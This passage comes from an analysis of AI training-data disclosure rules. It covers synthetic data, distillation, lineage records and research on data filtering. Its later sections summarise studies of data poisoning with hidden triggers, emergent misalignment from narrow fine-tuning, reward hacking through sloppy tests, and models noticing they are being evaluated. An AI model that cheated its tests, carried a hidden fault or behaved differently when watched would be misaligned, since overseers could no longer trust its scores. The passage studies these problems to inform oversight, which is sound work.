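### Website lists and synthetic-data recipes

xAI's lawyers mention soft drinks among the products that trade secrets protect, while the law's supporters talk about ingredient labels. The two comparisons are compatible, because a drinks company prints the ingredients on the can and keeps the recipe secret. For synthetic data, the name of the generator model is something like an ingredient. The recipe would include the seed data, the prompts, the rules for discarding bad output and the proportions in the final mix.

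This recipe is probably a stronger trade secret than most lists of websites, because a rival can't easily infer the prompts and proportions from the finished model. A list of websites is harder to keep secret because site owners can often see in their server logs which crawlers have visited. If Open Future is right, the big developers' lists would be nearly identical anyway.

xAI nevertheless puts more weight on its sources. In its reply brief to the Ninth Circuit, it argued that even a partial account of them could show rivals what to collect, as Popular AI reports. That is plausible for an archive that nobody else has noticed, since a competitor could copy it within days of learning that it exists. It is not plausible for Common Crawl. The argument therefore depends on which sources xAI would have to name, and it has not identified them.

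xAI also cites AB 2013's question about synthetic data in its takings argument. But answering "yes" tells competitors almost nothing now that the practice is so common. The EU template also asks for the names of some generator models, but not for the recipe. A company may have other reasons to hide a generator's name, such as avoiding a dispute with the model's owner, but those don't make the name a valuable secret.

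NVIDIA and Moonshot have published much about how they make synthetic data and still compete, which weakens any claim that publishing a recipe is always ruinous. But some recipes may still be valuable to rivals, and NVIDIA has less reason than some developers to guard its own, because it earns most of its money from chips and gains when other companies train more models. A law that made every developer publish its prompts and proportions would face a stronger takings claim than the one xAI has brought against AB 2013. Legislators could reduce that risk by having developers give the recipe to a regulator in confidence.

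## Why is synthetic data hard to describe in a disclosure?

Even a developer willing to publish its whole recipe for synthetic data would have trouble summarising it. A developer can normally list a web page's address, date and owner, but a synthetic text has several origins. Some of the data that shapes a model also never becomes a dataset. Sometimes the developer doesn't know that a text is synthetic, or has reasons to hide which model wrote it.

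### One text with several origins

NVIDIA's graduate-level science questions for its Nano model are an example of synthetic data that is hard to describe. People wrote the seed documents, NVIDIA selected those documents and wrote the prompt, and a Qwen model wrote the questions and answers, drawing on whatever data Alibaba had used to train it.

Different readers need to know about different parts of this process. A publisher wants to know about the documents, while Alibaba may want to know about the use of its model. A researcher who wonders why the Nano model is good at chemistry would learn most from the prompt and the selection of documents. The description "synthetic data generated with Qwen" is accurate but useful only to Alibaba.

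The EU template sorts data mainly by how the developer got it, so synthetic text can appear in four sections. Section 2.5 covers data that the developer generated or ordered. Synthetic text can also be in a public dataset or a private dataset that the developer bought ready-made. It can also come from scraping, since the European Commission includes "synthetic data libraries" among its examples of scraped websites. None of the four sections requires the developer to state an amount, so a reader can't calculate the total even after finding all the synthetic data.

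This also limits what a "no" in section 2.5 means. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compares eleven entries and lists the Swiss model Apertus as trained on public datasets but not on synthetic data. The "no" for synthetic data establishes only that the developer neither made nor commissioned any. The public datasets could still contain text that models wrote.

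### Rewritten pages

When a model rewrites web pages from Common Crawl, the wording is new but the facts come from the people who wrote the pages. A developer could defend reporting the result in either of two ways. The Commission says that filtering and pre-processing a public collection doesn't turn it into a new dataset, so a developer that regards rewriting as pre-processing would list Common Crawl and leave out the model that did the rewriting. A developer that regards the result as synthetic would name the model and might leave out Common Crawl.

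The Commission distinguishes training directly on a model's outputs from using a model to "clean or enrich" data, but some data fits both descriptions. If a model generates a tidied version of a page, every word of that version is the model's output, just as in a rewrite. Checking whether the meaning is preserved doesn't reliably separate cleaning from rewriting either, because Moonshot checks that its rewrites keep the meaning of the source. A test based on whether the author's sentences remain would count a faithful translation as synthetic, though few people would call a translated novel a new work.

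The amount of synthetic data in a disclosure depends heavily on whether rewrites of existing text count as synthetic. If they don't, the synthetic text that DatologyAI generated for Trinity Large and its smaller related models would shrink from more than 8 trillion tokens to somewhat over 1.5 trillion, and Phi-4's synthetic share would fall from 55% to 40%.

### Reinforcement learning

A developer can describe the problems it set for reinforcement learning and how it scored the answers. But the model learned from its own attempts at those problems, which may exist only briefly unless someone saves them.

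The EU template doesn't fit training in which a model learns from its own graded attempts well. Developers report the size of their data before training, when none of the attempts exist yet. Section 2.5 covers output from "another AI model", but these attempts come from the model being trained. If an AI model grades the attempts, the developer must report the grader, because the Commission counts AI feedback as synthetic data. If an ordinary program checks the answers, as is often possible in mathematics and coding, the developer arguably has nothing to report in Section 2.5.

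Leaving reinforcement learning out of a disclosure is a large omission for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI used reinforcement learning on all three GPT-5.6 models, rewarding the chains of reasoning that led to successful output. OpenAI's summary for the later GPT-6 Astra doesn't mention reinforcement learning, but it says that other models may generate examples for reasoning and coding, and that professionals helped create examples of office work. Readers can't tell whether GPT-6 Astra was trained on ten thousand problems or ten million, or which subjects they covered.

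### AI text on the web

People have been posting chatbot answers online since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, often without saying so. OpenAI's crawled data for GPT-6 Astra runs to May 2026, so the last three and a half years of that data come from a web that contains such answers.

Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes a statement in which DeepSeek acknowledged that its base model, meaning the model before post-training, may have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models because some web pages contained a significant number of their answers. DeepSeek added that it did not intentionally include OpenAI's synthetic data in the "cooldown", the final part of pre-training, and that all the data in that phase was "naturally occurring". Used this way, the term includes ChatGPT answers that people pasted into forums.

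A company that scrapes other people's chatbot answers can truthfully leave them out of what it discloses about synthetic data under either law. Section 2.5 of the EU template covers only synthetic data that the developer made or ordered, and California's law requires developers to disclose whether they used synthetic data *generation*.

The amount of AI-written text in a web crawl could easily exceed what some developers generate on purpose. If a tenth of a 10-trillion-token crawl were AI-written, that would be 1 trillion tokens, more than three times the 290 billion distinct tokens of synthetic text that Microsoft used for Phi-4. The one-tenth share is an assumption, and OpenAI gives no estimate for its own crawl. A developer could run a detection tool over every page, but the tool would make mistakes, and some pages have no correct label because a person edited a chatbot's draft.

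Collection dates would give readers a rough upper limit on how much chatbot text a dataset contains, because pages collected before late 2022 contain little of it. This is another reason to want the dates of the Common Crawl snapshots, which OpenAI didn't provide.

### Training on a rival's outputs

Some developers may leave a generator model out of a summary because they had no permission to use it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using its Claude models to improve their own. It said they had generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. Anthropic calls distillation itself legitimate and notes that frontier developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones.

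On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). The White House has said that Chinese firms are using distillation to gain an advantage (Ruwitch, 2026, *Allegations of AI distillation spark debate about IP theft*).

It is unclear whether distillation without permission is illegal. *Stealing the mind of a machine* (Karim, 2026) argues that it may not infringe copyright, because copyright may not protect AI output. A company that opens fraudulent accounts to distill a model could still be breaking a contract.

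These accusations come from competitors, and DeepSeek states in the DeepSeek-V4 model card that it acquires and uses all its data legally. But the accusations show a weakness in section 2.5. A developer that had secretly distilled Claude would have to name Claude in a public document, which Anthropic could use against it. If it left the name out, it would risk a fine only if the AI Office found out.

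Maynard could find no EU summary for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This isn't necessarily a breach, he notes, because the duty depends on whether Moonshot put the model on the EU market. MiniMax (2026) published a summary for its model M3, dated 22 July, and entered "None" in the field for model dependencies. That field covers only whether the developer modified or fine-tuned an existing model, so "None" would be correct even for a model distilled from a rival's. OpenAI likewise states that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification of a prior model, although OpenAI used at least three earlier models to generate training data for it.

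Disclosing amounts wouldn't necessarily draw attention to distillation either. At 1,000 tokens each, the 16 million exchanges with Claude would total 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the 15.5 trillion that Moonshot used to pre-train Kimi K2. Moonshot's share would be even smaller, because Anthropic's figure covers three companies. But 16 billion tokens would be a lot for post-training, nearly half of what Hugging Face used for SmolLM3.

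The generators that developers name are probably not a representative sample of those they use. NVIDIA can list Qwen and DeepSeek models openly because anyone can download them and their licences allow training on their output under certain conditions. A developer that broke another company's terms by training on its model's output has strong reason not to name that model.

### Following GPT-6 Astra's generators back

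OpenAI should be one of the easier developers to trace because it has published several summaries and names only its own models in them. For GPT-6 Astra, it reported synthetic text, images, audio and video generated with its own general-purpose models, "including GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4".

The word "including" means there may be others. OpenAI also uses "specialized internal and third-party models" where training data is scarce, for example in certain languages or formats. It doesn't name these models or describe their training data, although the Commission asks for a general description of that data in some cases. OpenAI used the same wording in its summaries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2.

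A reader would next look up the three named generators, but has to search for each one's summary because OpenAI didn't provide the links the template asks for.

| Model | OpenAI's summary | Generators named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September 2026 | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | Found for the Luna version only | Depends on which version OpenAI used |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 July 2026 | GPT-5.4 |
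| GPT-5.4 | Found for the Nano version only | Unknown for the full-size model |
| GPT-5.2 | 30 July 2026 | GPT-5, "o-series models", "GPT-4 family models" |

GPT-5.6 is the name of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, and OpenAI doesn't specify which of them generated the data. AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026) evaluates Luna's summary and notes that the lab could find no equivalent summary for Sol or Terra.

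OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) names only GPT-5.4 as a generator, again after the word "including", so there may be others. Readers can't trace the data further back, because the AI Accountability Lab lists a summary for GPT-5.4 Nano but not for GPT-5.4 itself, and they can't assume that OpenAI trained both models on the same data.

OpenAI gives February 2026 as the latest collection date for GPT-5.5's training data, but the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated 5 March. Either OpenAI generated the synthetic data with GPT-5.4 before releasing that model, or it doesn't count generating data as collecting it. The first is plausible, since a developer can use its own models before release. In that case, the generator may have been an unfinished version of GPT-5.4 that differed from the released model.

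No summary connects GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.2, so a reader who moves from one to the other is guessing. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) names GPT-5 and two older groups of models, the o-series and the GPT-4 models. The AI Accountability Lab lists no summary for GPT-5, and OpenAI has until August 2027 to publish summaries for the two older groups.

OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, don't fill these gaps. The GPT-5.6 card describes the data in the same general terms OpenAI used for GPT-5 and doesn't name a generator model.

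AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) evaluates an earlier version of OpenAI's summary, dated 26 June, and gives the section on synthetic and other data 92.73% for transparency, the best score of any section. The evaluators note that readers may be unable to identify the exact generator, that the list may be incomplete, and that OpenAI doesn't describe what the generators learned from. They rate the first two problems as minor and the third as medium. The score is a fair measure of how well OpenAI answered the Commission's questions, but those questions require so little that a developer can answer them almost perfectly and still leave readers unable to trace the data back more than two steps.

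Training data can also be hard to trace when a developer builds directly on an older model. Mistral says its Ministral 3 3B depends on Mistral Small 3.1, which was released in March 2025. Much of what Ministral 3 learned presumably came from the older model's training, but Mistral doesn't have to publish a summary for Mistral Small 3.1 until August 2027.

### How much a complete chain would reveal

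To estimate what readers could learn if every generator had a full summary, suppose that each model gets 40% of its training data from its predecessor and that its summary fully describes the other 60%. The 40% figure is the synthetic share of Phi-4's pre-training data, used here because OpenAI hasn't published its own figure.

The first summary then accounts for 60% of the newest model's data. The predecessor's summary accounts for 60% of the remaining 40%, which adds 24 points and brings the total to 84%. A third summary brings it to 93.6%. In general:

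share traced after n summaries = 1 − 0.4ⁿ

A reader could trace nearly all of a model's training data with three disclosure documents if each model took only a small share of its data from its predecessor. If that share were 70%, the reader could trace only about 66%.

GPT-6 Astra has at least three generators, which makes the result worse than with one. Suppose its 40% of synthetic data came equally from GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. If only GPT-5.5 had a usable summary, the reader could trace 60% directly and another 8% through GPT-5.5, or 68% in total. Tracing further back wouldn't help, because GPT-5.5's only named generator has no summary. Treating Luna's summary as a description of all three GPT-5.6 models would add 8 points. Even these figures are generous, because they assume that OpenAI fully described its human data, but it named only one public dataset and no scraped websites.

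The calculation also assumes that a model's output inherits the mix of its training data, so if 5% of a generator's training data were legal text, 5% of its output would count as coming from legal text. In practice, the output depends on the prompt. If OpenAI had GPT-5.5 write only programming exercises, those would draw mainly on the code in its training data, and a summary of all that data would be a poor guide to their sources. The calculation also leaves out seed data, which can add new human material at every step.

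The percentages also don't measure how much each source influences the model, since a token count barely reflects post-training and may ignore repeated passes over the same data. The untraced 6.4% could matter more than its size suggests, because a model can pass on traits to another model trained on the data it generates.

### Size bands and the synthetic share

Readers can't replace the assumed 40% with a real figure, because developers report human and synthetic text together in a single size band. If one developer trained on 11 trillion tokens of human text and a thousand synthetic examples, and another trained on 1 trillion human tokens and 11 trillion synthetic ones, both would tick "more than 10 trillion tokens" and answer yes to the question about synthetic data.

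OpenAI ticked that band for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so a reader can't tell whether the synthetic share changed over those nine months. The only band that changed was the one for video, which moved from the middle to the top between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The European Commission also lets developers leave "dynamic datasets" out of the estimate, but its template doesn't define the term. A developer might argue that it covers a synthetic collection that keeps growing during training.

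OpenAI's descriptions of the content don't help either. It reports synthetic audio and video in section 2.5, but mentions only publicly available material in its general description of its audio and video data. Both could be true if the synthetic part is small.

Developers can be more precise if they choose. Maynard found that Bria AI had entered "up to 19.2 billion tokens" and "479 million images" in the size fields. The Commission could ask for a separate figure for synthetic data without changing much else in the form.

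### Keeping records of data lineage

Developers could avoid many of these problems by recording data lineage, meaning where each piece of data came from and which models wrote or changed it. This is easiest during generation, because a program that sends a page to a generator model already has the page, the prompt and the model's name, and only needs to save a reference to each.

Keeping a record for each synthetic text would take little extra storage. NVIDIA rewrote web pages into 2.1 trillion tokens of new text, which would be 3 billion texts if they averaged 700 tokens each. At 100 bytes per text, the records would take up 300 gigabytes. The text itself, at about four bytes per token, would take up 8.4 terabytes, so the records would add less than 4%.

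Storing the text a model generates during reinforcement learning would also be manageable. If a model goes through 50,000 problems ten times, makes 16 attempts at each problem per pass, and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, it produces 80 billion tokens, or about 320 gigabytes. A frontier developer may generate many times more, but it could keep a sample, or just the problems and the scoring rules.

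Some developers already publish part of this information. NVIDIA's model card for Nemotron 3 Ultra names the generators of about 50 synthetic datasets, so a company can track generators even when it trains on 20 trillion tokens. Hugging Face reported only public datasets and synthetic data for SmolLM3, so a reader can download most or all of the human material. SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 also have public token counts for pre-training and post-training separately. Nobody could work out such figures from OpenAI's size bands.

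Keeping records of synthetic data is probably harder for a large developer than for open projects like these. SmolLM3 has only 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a company like OpenAI probably has many more teams producing synthetic data for many more purposes. But a company with so many datasets also has more need of records, for example to find out which one caused a fault, and NVIDIA's experience suggests that size alone doesn't prevent a developer from keeping them.

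Lineage records have limits. NVIDIA can record that Qwen rewrote a page, but not what Qwen was trained on unless Alibaba publishes that. The records also won't identify chatbot answers on scraped pages, and a developer that secretly distilled a rival's model could keep that part private.

Developers may no longer be able to describe the training data of older generators. OpenAI used the GPT-4 family, which dates back to 2023, to generate data for GPT-5.2. If OpenAI didn't record what it trained those older models on, it may be unable to reconstruct the information now. The Commission allows gaps in the summaries of models that old, as long as the developer explains the gaps.

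## What does a description of training data reveal about a model's risks?

Even a complete record of where a model's training data came from would leave many questions about the model's risks unanswered. Such a record helps most when a risk depends on whether the data contained a certain kind of material, such as text in a less common language or illegal images. It helps much less with behaviour that a model picks up from a few documents or from practising a task.

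### What readers can learn from a summary

The European Commission asks how developers removed illegal content because a model might otherwise reproduce it and spread it widely. OpenAI's list of possible methods for GPT-6 Astra shows that the company has a screening process, but not how much illegal material it found. An omission can be more informative than an answer like this. In August, the AI Accountability Lab noticed that xAI hadn't mentioned child abuse images in this part of its disclosure, which gave regulators reason to ask whether the company had screened for them.

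OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra's training data as multilingual, with "strong English coverage" and "substantial representation" of the EU's 24 official languages. A bank in Malta can't tell from this description whether the data contained a million words of Maltese or a billion. But the description does give the bank a reason to test the model in Maltese before using it, and to check whether it refuses dangerous requests as reliably as it does in English.

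The answers about user data point to a privacy risk, because a model can memorise text from ChatGPT conversations and repeat it to someone else. Training on encyclopedias doesn't create this risk. OpenAI says it filters its data to reduce personal information, but it doesn't say how much is left. Researchers can use these answers to decide what to test for, but they still have to test the model to find out whether it reveals personal information.

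Test questions that leak into the training data are a less obvious risk because they inflate the model's scores. A leak would make the model look more dangerous than it is if the test measures hacking skill and, worse, safer than it is if the test measures whether it refuses harmful requests.

The EU template has no question about whether test questions leaked into the training data, and OpenAI didn't raise the subject, so readers can't tell whether it searched its data for them. OpenAI gave 6 August 2026 as the latest date for GPT-6 Astra's data, which rules out a leak only for tests written after that date. Synthetic data makes a search for leaked questions harder, because a program that looks for exact wording will miss a question that a generator model has rephrased. OpenAI also says that specialised models may have written training examples for "evaluation", but it doesn't explain how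 closely these resemble the tests it later used.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more useful here. In an update six days after release, the company clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training. The questions in those tests can't have been in the training data, though similar ones could have been.

### Filtering out hazardous knowledge

Supporters of disclosure want to know whether a developer kept dangerous scientific knowledge out of its training data. This is worth knowing only if excluding that knowledge makes a model safer. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, is the most detailed public test of whether it does.

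They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens, and varied which documents the models saw. They wanted to remove knowledge related to biological weapons. To measure it without handling truly dangerous information, they used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test that experts wrote about neighbouring, fairly harmless subjects. Its six topics are:

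- virology with both peaceful and harmful uses
- bioweapons and bioterrorism
- reverse genetics and easy genetic editing
- enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic
- viral vectors, which carry genes into cells
- "expanding access"

To build the filter, O'Brien and colleagues used a Llama model to extract technical terms from thousands of research papers on these topics. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms. A weaker version applied the same rule to data for the main phase of training, but for the final phase it used a small classifier to check each flagged document and kept those classified as harmless. Even the most computationally demanding version of the pipeline added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

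| Model | Documents removed, main phase | Documents removed, final phase | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, answers judged separately | General knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | none | none | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 8.4% | 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 8.4% | 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing scores about 25% on either version of WMDP-Bio. The filtered models scored close to that when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. On ordinary multiple choice, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of that remaining lead may come from test-taking skill. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP-Bio, and some clues may remain even though the researchers dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone.

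The filter was most effective against retraining. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, and train it further on any data. Safeguards that developers add after pre-training usually fail within several hundred steps of such training. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, on 305 million tokens of papers about the hazardous topics. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text restored none of the knowledge, but it quickly undid the best rival safeguard.

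That resistance is high compared with other methods, but low in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone who already had suitable data could reverse the filter for less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues think the data is the real obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. They concede that nobody knows how good the data has to be.

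A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer before the question, filtered and unfiltered models both did well. Adding a second safeguard after training prevented this, but combining the passages with retraining defeated every defence the researchers tried. A model with a search tool might therefore make up for what the filter removed, at least where the information is easy to find, though a person could then find it too.

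The researchers also had Claude rewrite the hazardous papers with false information and mixed this synthetic data into training, hoping to confuse the model. Instead, further training on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the models exploit patterns in the test. Someone who read that a developer had trained on deliberately false biology might reasonably but wrongly expect a safer model.

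Filtering training data seems to keep a model from learning precise facts but not from picking up habits such as rudeness. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier projects by other researchers in which models trained on data filtered for toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. They guess that a model can be rude or obliging without any precise knowledge, and that it may need to have seen bad behaviour to recognise it. Precise scientific facts, by contrast, come from a small set of documents that a filter can catch. If that is right, a developer's statement that it removed harmful content suggests a lower risk that the model will help with weapons, but possibly a higher risk of toxicity.

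All this evidence comes from fairly small models with no training in chat or following instructions. It still supports using data filtering as one of the safeguards for open-weight models.

### What developers say about their filters

A useful description of a filter has to be much more specific than anything in the current summaries. O'Brien and colleagues trained another model with the same kind of two-stage filter but a more lenient cutoff for the classifier, and the share of documents removed in the final phase fell from about 5% to 2%. The description "We used a keyword list and a classifier" would fit both filters. When they wrote in 2025, several frontier developers had said they filtered their pre-training data for harmful content, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

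Stella Biderman, a co-author, told Fortune (2025) that the big companies "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it". OpenAI had given a hint that year, writing in the model card for its open-weight model that it had filtered the pre-training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge".

That sentence is more informative about weapons than OpenAI's seven-page summary for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says in the summary that it filtered text, images, audio and video for "safety", which could refer to pathogens, pornography or swearing. It could have mentioned biology in the optional field for other information about data processing, but it entered "N/A". OpenAI may well have filtered out material on pathogens anyway.

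### Later research on filtering

At about the same time, Anthropic removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data and trained the model from scratch on the rest (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). Filtering lowered the score on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction because it counts only the part of the score above the 25% a model would get by guessing. Scores on harmless tests did not fall significantly. However, the three-point drop was modest, and the score had little room to fall because it was already close to guessing.

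The researchers compared several classifiers on documents that Claude had written for the purpose, and a large model with written instructions did best. But when they added it as a second check on real training data, the model trained on the filtered data unexpectedly did slightly better on the hazardous questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. A developer could honestly publish its classifier's excellent accuracy and still give readers the wrong idea about the model, so the finished model's score matters more.

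Filters that work on whole documents also miss short passages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from English web pages that occasionally quoted a French sentence. Nobody would have guessed this from a list of sources. Rathi and Radford tried removing individual tokens instead, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, became so poor at predicting medical text that an unfiltered model could match it with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the unfiltered model needed about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filter became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for frontier models, although those are much larger than any model tested.

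Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text and could help someone design a dangerous virus. They left viral proteins out of the training data and compared the results across model sizes. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. However, training the largest filtered model on the missing viral proteins restored its performance for at most about $80. A disclosure that viral proteins were excluded would therefore be accurate at release but a poor guide to what people could do with the model a week later. It would be more informative for a closed model, whose parameters outsiders can't alter.

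Conversely, hazardous material in the training data no longer has to mean hazardous knowledge in the product. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM, a method developed with the company AE Studio. When the model trains on virology text, only a separate virology module learns from it, and the developer can delete that module afterwards. With four such modules, one training run yields 16 versions of a model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports that the results closely match those of filtering the training data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests a similar idea on harmless stand-ins such as Spanish, and predicts that a model treated this way could still use dangerous information that someone supplies.

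Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any Claude model. If it does, the training-data summaries for the versions with and without the virology module could be identical. *DETER* (2026) explores using hazardous text during pre-training to make a model harder to retrain on that subject later. A reader who treated every mention of virology papers as a warning would misjudge a model trained this way.

### Small amounts of data with large effects

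The EU template's 3% limit for naming public datasets is based on the assumption that large datasets matter most, which is reasonable for copyright and the general character of a model but not for security. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents in the training data to give a model a hidden fault. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 such documents were enough at every model size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

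For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If all of the model's training text had come from public datasets, the developer could have left unnamed a dataset more than 18,000 times their size. Naming the dataset that contained them wouldn't reveal them either, because they could be inside Common Crawl, which nearly every developer names.

The main experiment tested a mild fault that made the model produce nonsense, and the result may not hold for more complicated faults or for models the size of GPT-6 Astra. As with illegal images, a list of datasets would still help identify which developers had used a public collection later found to be poisoned.

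A developer can also introduce risks through its own data. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't warn the user. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to some questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. This effect didn't appear in a control experiment in which the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class.

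The control experiment shows a problem with judging a model by its sources. The two datasets contained much the same code but differed in the request around it. A developer filling in the EU template would describe either dataset as synthetic text, or perhaps as source code.

Training on risky financial advice can make a model misaligned, as training on insecure code can. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, gave no misaligned answers before this training and 40.7% after it. Its score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Someone who saw the training data summarized as "financial data" would probably expect a model that handled financial questions well.

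The effect is broad but uneven. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow training helped predict how badly it would answer them afterwards. The outcome depends on the starting model as well as the new data, so two companies could train on the same examples and get different results. These experiments show that the subject of a dataset is a poor guide to what a model will learn from it. They don't establish that a few thousand bad examples would spoil a frontier model, because harmful examples dominated the fine-tuning, and a commercial developer would normally mix them with much other material. A model can also pass on traits through data that looks harmless.

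Chen and colleagues suggest that if descriptions of AI systems deceiving people teach models how to deceive, developers could try to prevent this by filtering out research papers on the subject. Chen and colleagues hadn't tested this. A developer that did it would remove very little text in pursuit of a large effect on behaviour, and readers of its training-data summary would not know about the filtering.

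### Skills from reinforcement learning

A list of training sources is most informative about knowledge that a model gets from reading. A skill that it gains through reinforcement learning isn't in any document beforehand. The description of a set of programming problems can be the same whether a model attempted each problem once or a thousand times, but the model that made a thousand attempts is likely to be a much better programmer. It may also be better at breaking into computers, since finding a bug to fix it and finding one to exploit it take similar skills.

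How a model's answers are scored during training matters as much as the problems it is given. Suppose two developers start with the same pre-trained model and the same 50,000 programming problems. One scores answers with careful automatic tests, while the other uses sloppy tests that a program can pass by cheating, for example by detecting the test and printing the expected answer. The second developer's model will earn points for cheating and may learn to do it elsewhere. Both developers could still describe their data to the European Commission in the same words.

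OpenAI's own statements suggest how much the public summary leaves out. *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, credits the model's abilities to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. In a safety overview, OpenAI says the model is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and attributes this to changes ranging from the composition of the pre-training data to the grading in reinforcement learning. The public summary describes neither the data composition nor the grading, though these are the changes a safety researcher would most like to read about.

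### Evaluations and frontier safety laws

For most of these risks, testing the finished model is more informative than reading about its data. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and nobody could have predicted that score from the summary of its training data. An evaluation measures the combined result of the documents, filters and reinforcement learning, including effects the developer didn't anticipate. It also works when the developer doesn't know which data caused a skill.

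But evaluations can miss risks too. Souly and colleagues note that ordinary tests can miss a hidden fault because the model behaves normally until it meets the trigger. Testers who fail to extract dangerous knowledge may not have tried hard enough. Models can also notice that they are being tested. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI discusses cases in which the model reasons about how it will be graded. After publication, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

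Information about training data can't replace tests, but it can supplement them, especially at these weak points. Testers can use it to decide which languages to try and which test questions to distrust, and to judge whether a model that refuses to answer might still have the knowledge.

Frontier safety laws have good reason to concentrate on things other than training data. A legislator worried about biological weapons cares much more about whether a model can help build one, and whether the company would hold it back, than about which websites it was trained on. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on safety frameworks, which set out how a company will assess and respond to severe risks, and on reports of serious incidents. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident under SB 53 and 72 hours under the RAISE Act. These reports can also reveal problems that were not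 apparent from the data or the tests.

A company's framework can still mention training data. One framework summarised by METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists data filtering as a safeguard, along with staged access to the model and monitoring after release. The company compares measured risks with set levels before deciding whether to go ahead. A description of a filter is more useful in this framework than in a public summary, because the framework ties the filter to a particular danger and to a decision. Readers still have to trust the company's account of how well the filter worked, unless the company publishes details like those in *Deep Ignorance*.

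| Risk | What an EU summary shows | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological or other weapons | Nothing required; at most, a general mention of safety filtering | What the developer removed and how; tests of the finished model, and of retrained copies if it is open-weight |
| Illegal images or text | Screening methods, in general terms | How much the screening found; independent checks of the data |
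| Poor performance or weak safeguards in some languages | Which languages the data covers, often vaguely | Amount of text per language; tests in each language |
| Repeating private information | Whether the developer used people's chats, and from which products | Tests of what the model has memorised |
| Misleading test scores | Latest date of data collection | A search for test questions in the data; new tests written after training |
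| Poisoned documents | Names of large public datasets | Records of where each document came from; tests designed to find hidden faults |
| Broad misbehaviour from narrow training | Types of data and some generator models | Examples of the post-training data; tests of behaviour on unrelated subjects |
| Dangerous skills from reinforcement learning | Little or nothing, apart from some AI graders | A description of the tasks and scoring; tests of the skills themselves |
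| Failures after release | Nothing | Monitoring and incident reports |

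## What can a model pass on through the data it writes?

A generator model can pass a trait to another model through text unrelated to the trait, so someone who read the whole dataset might find nothing wrong. Generated text can also contain passages the generator memorised, and it tends to be less varied than the text the generator learned from.

### Subliminal learning

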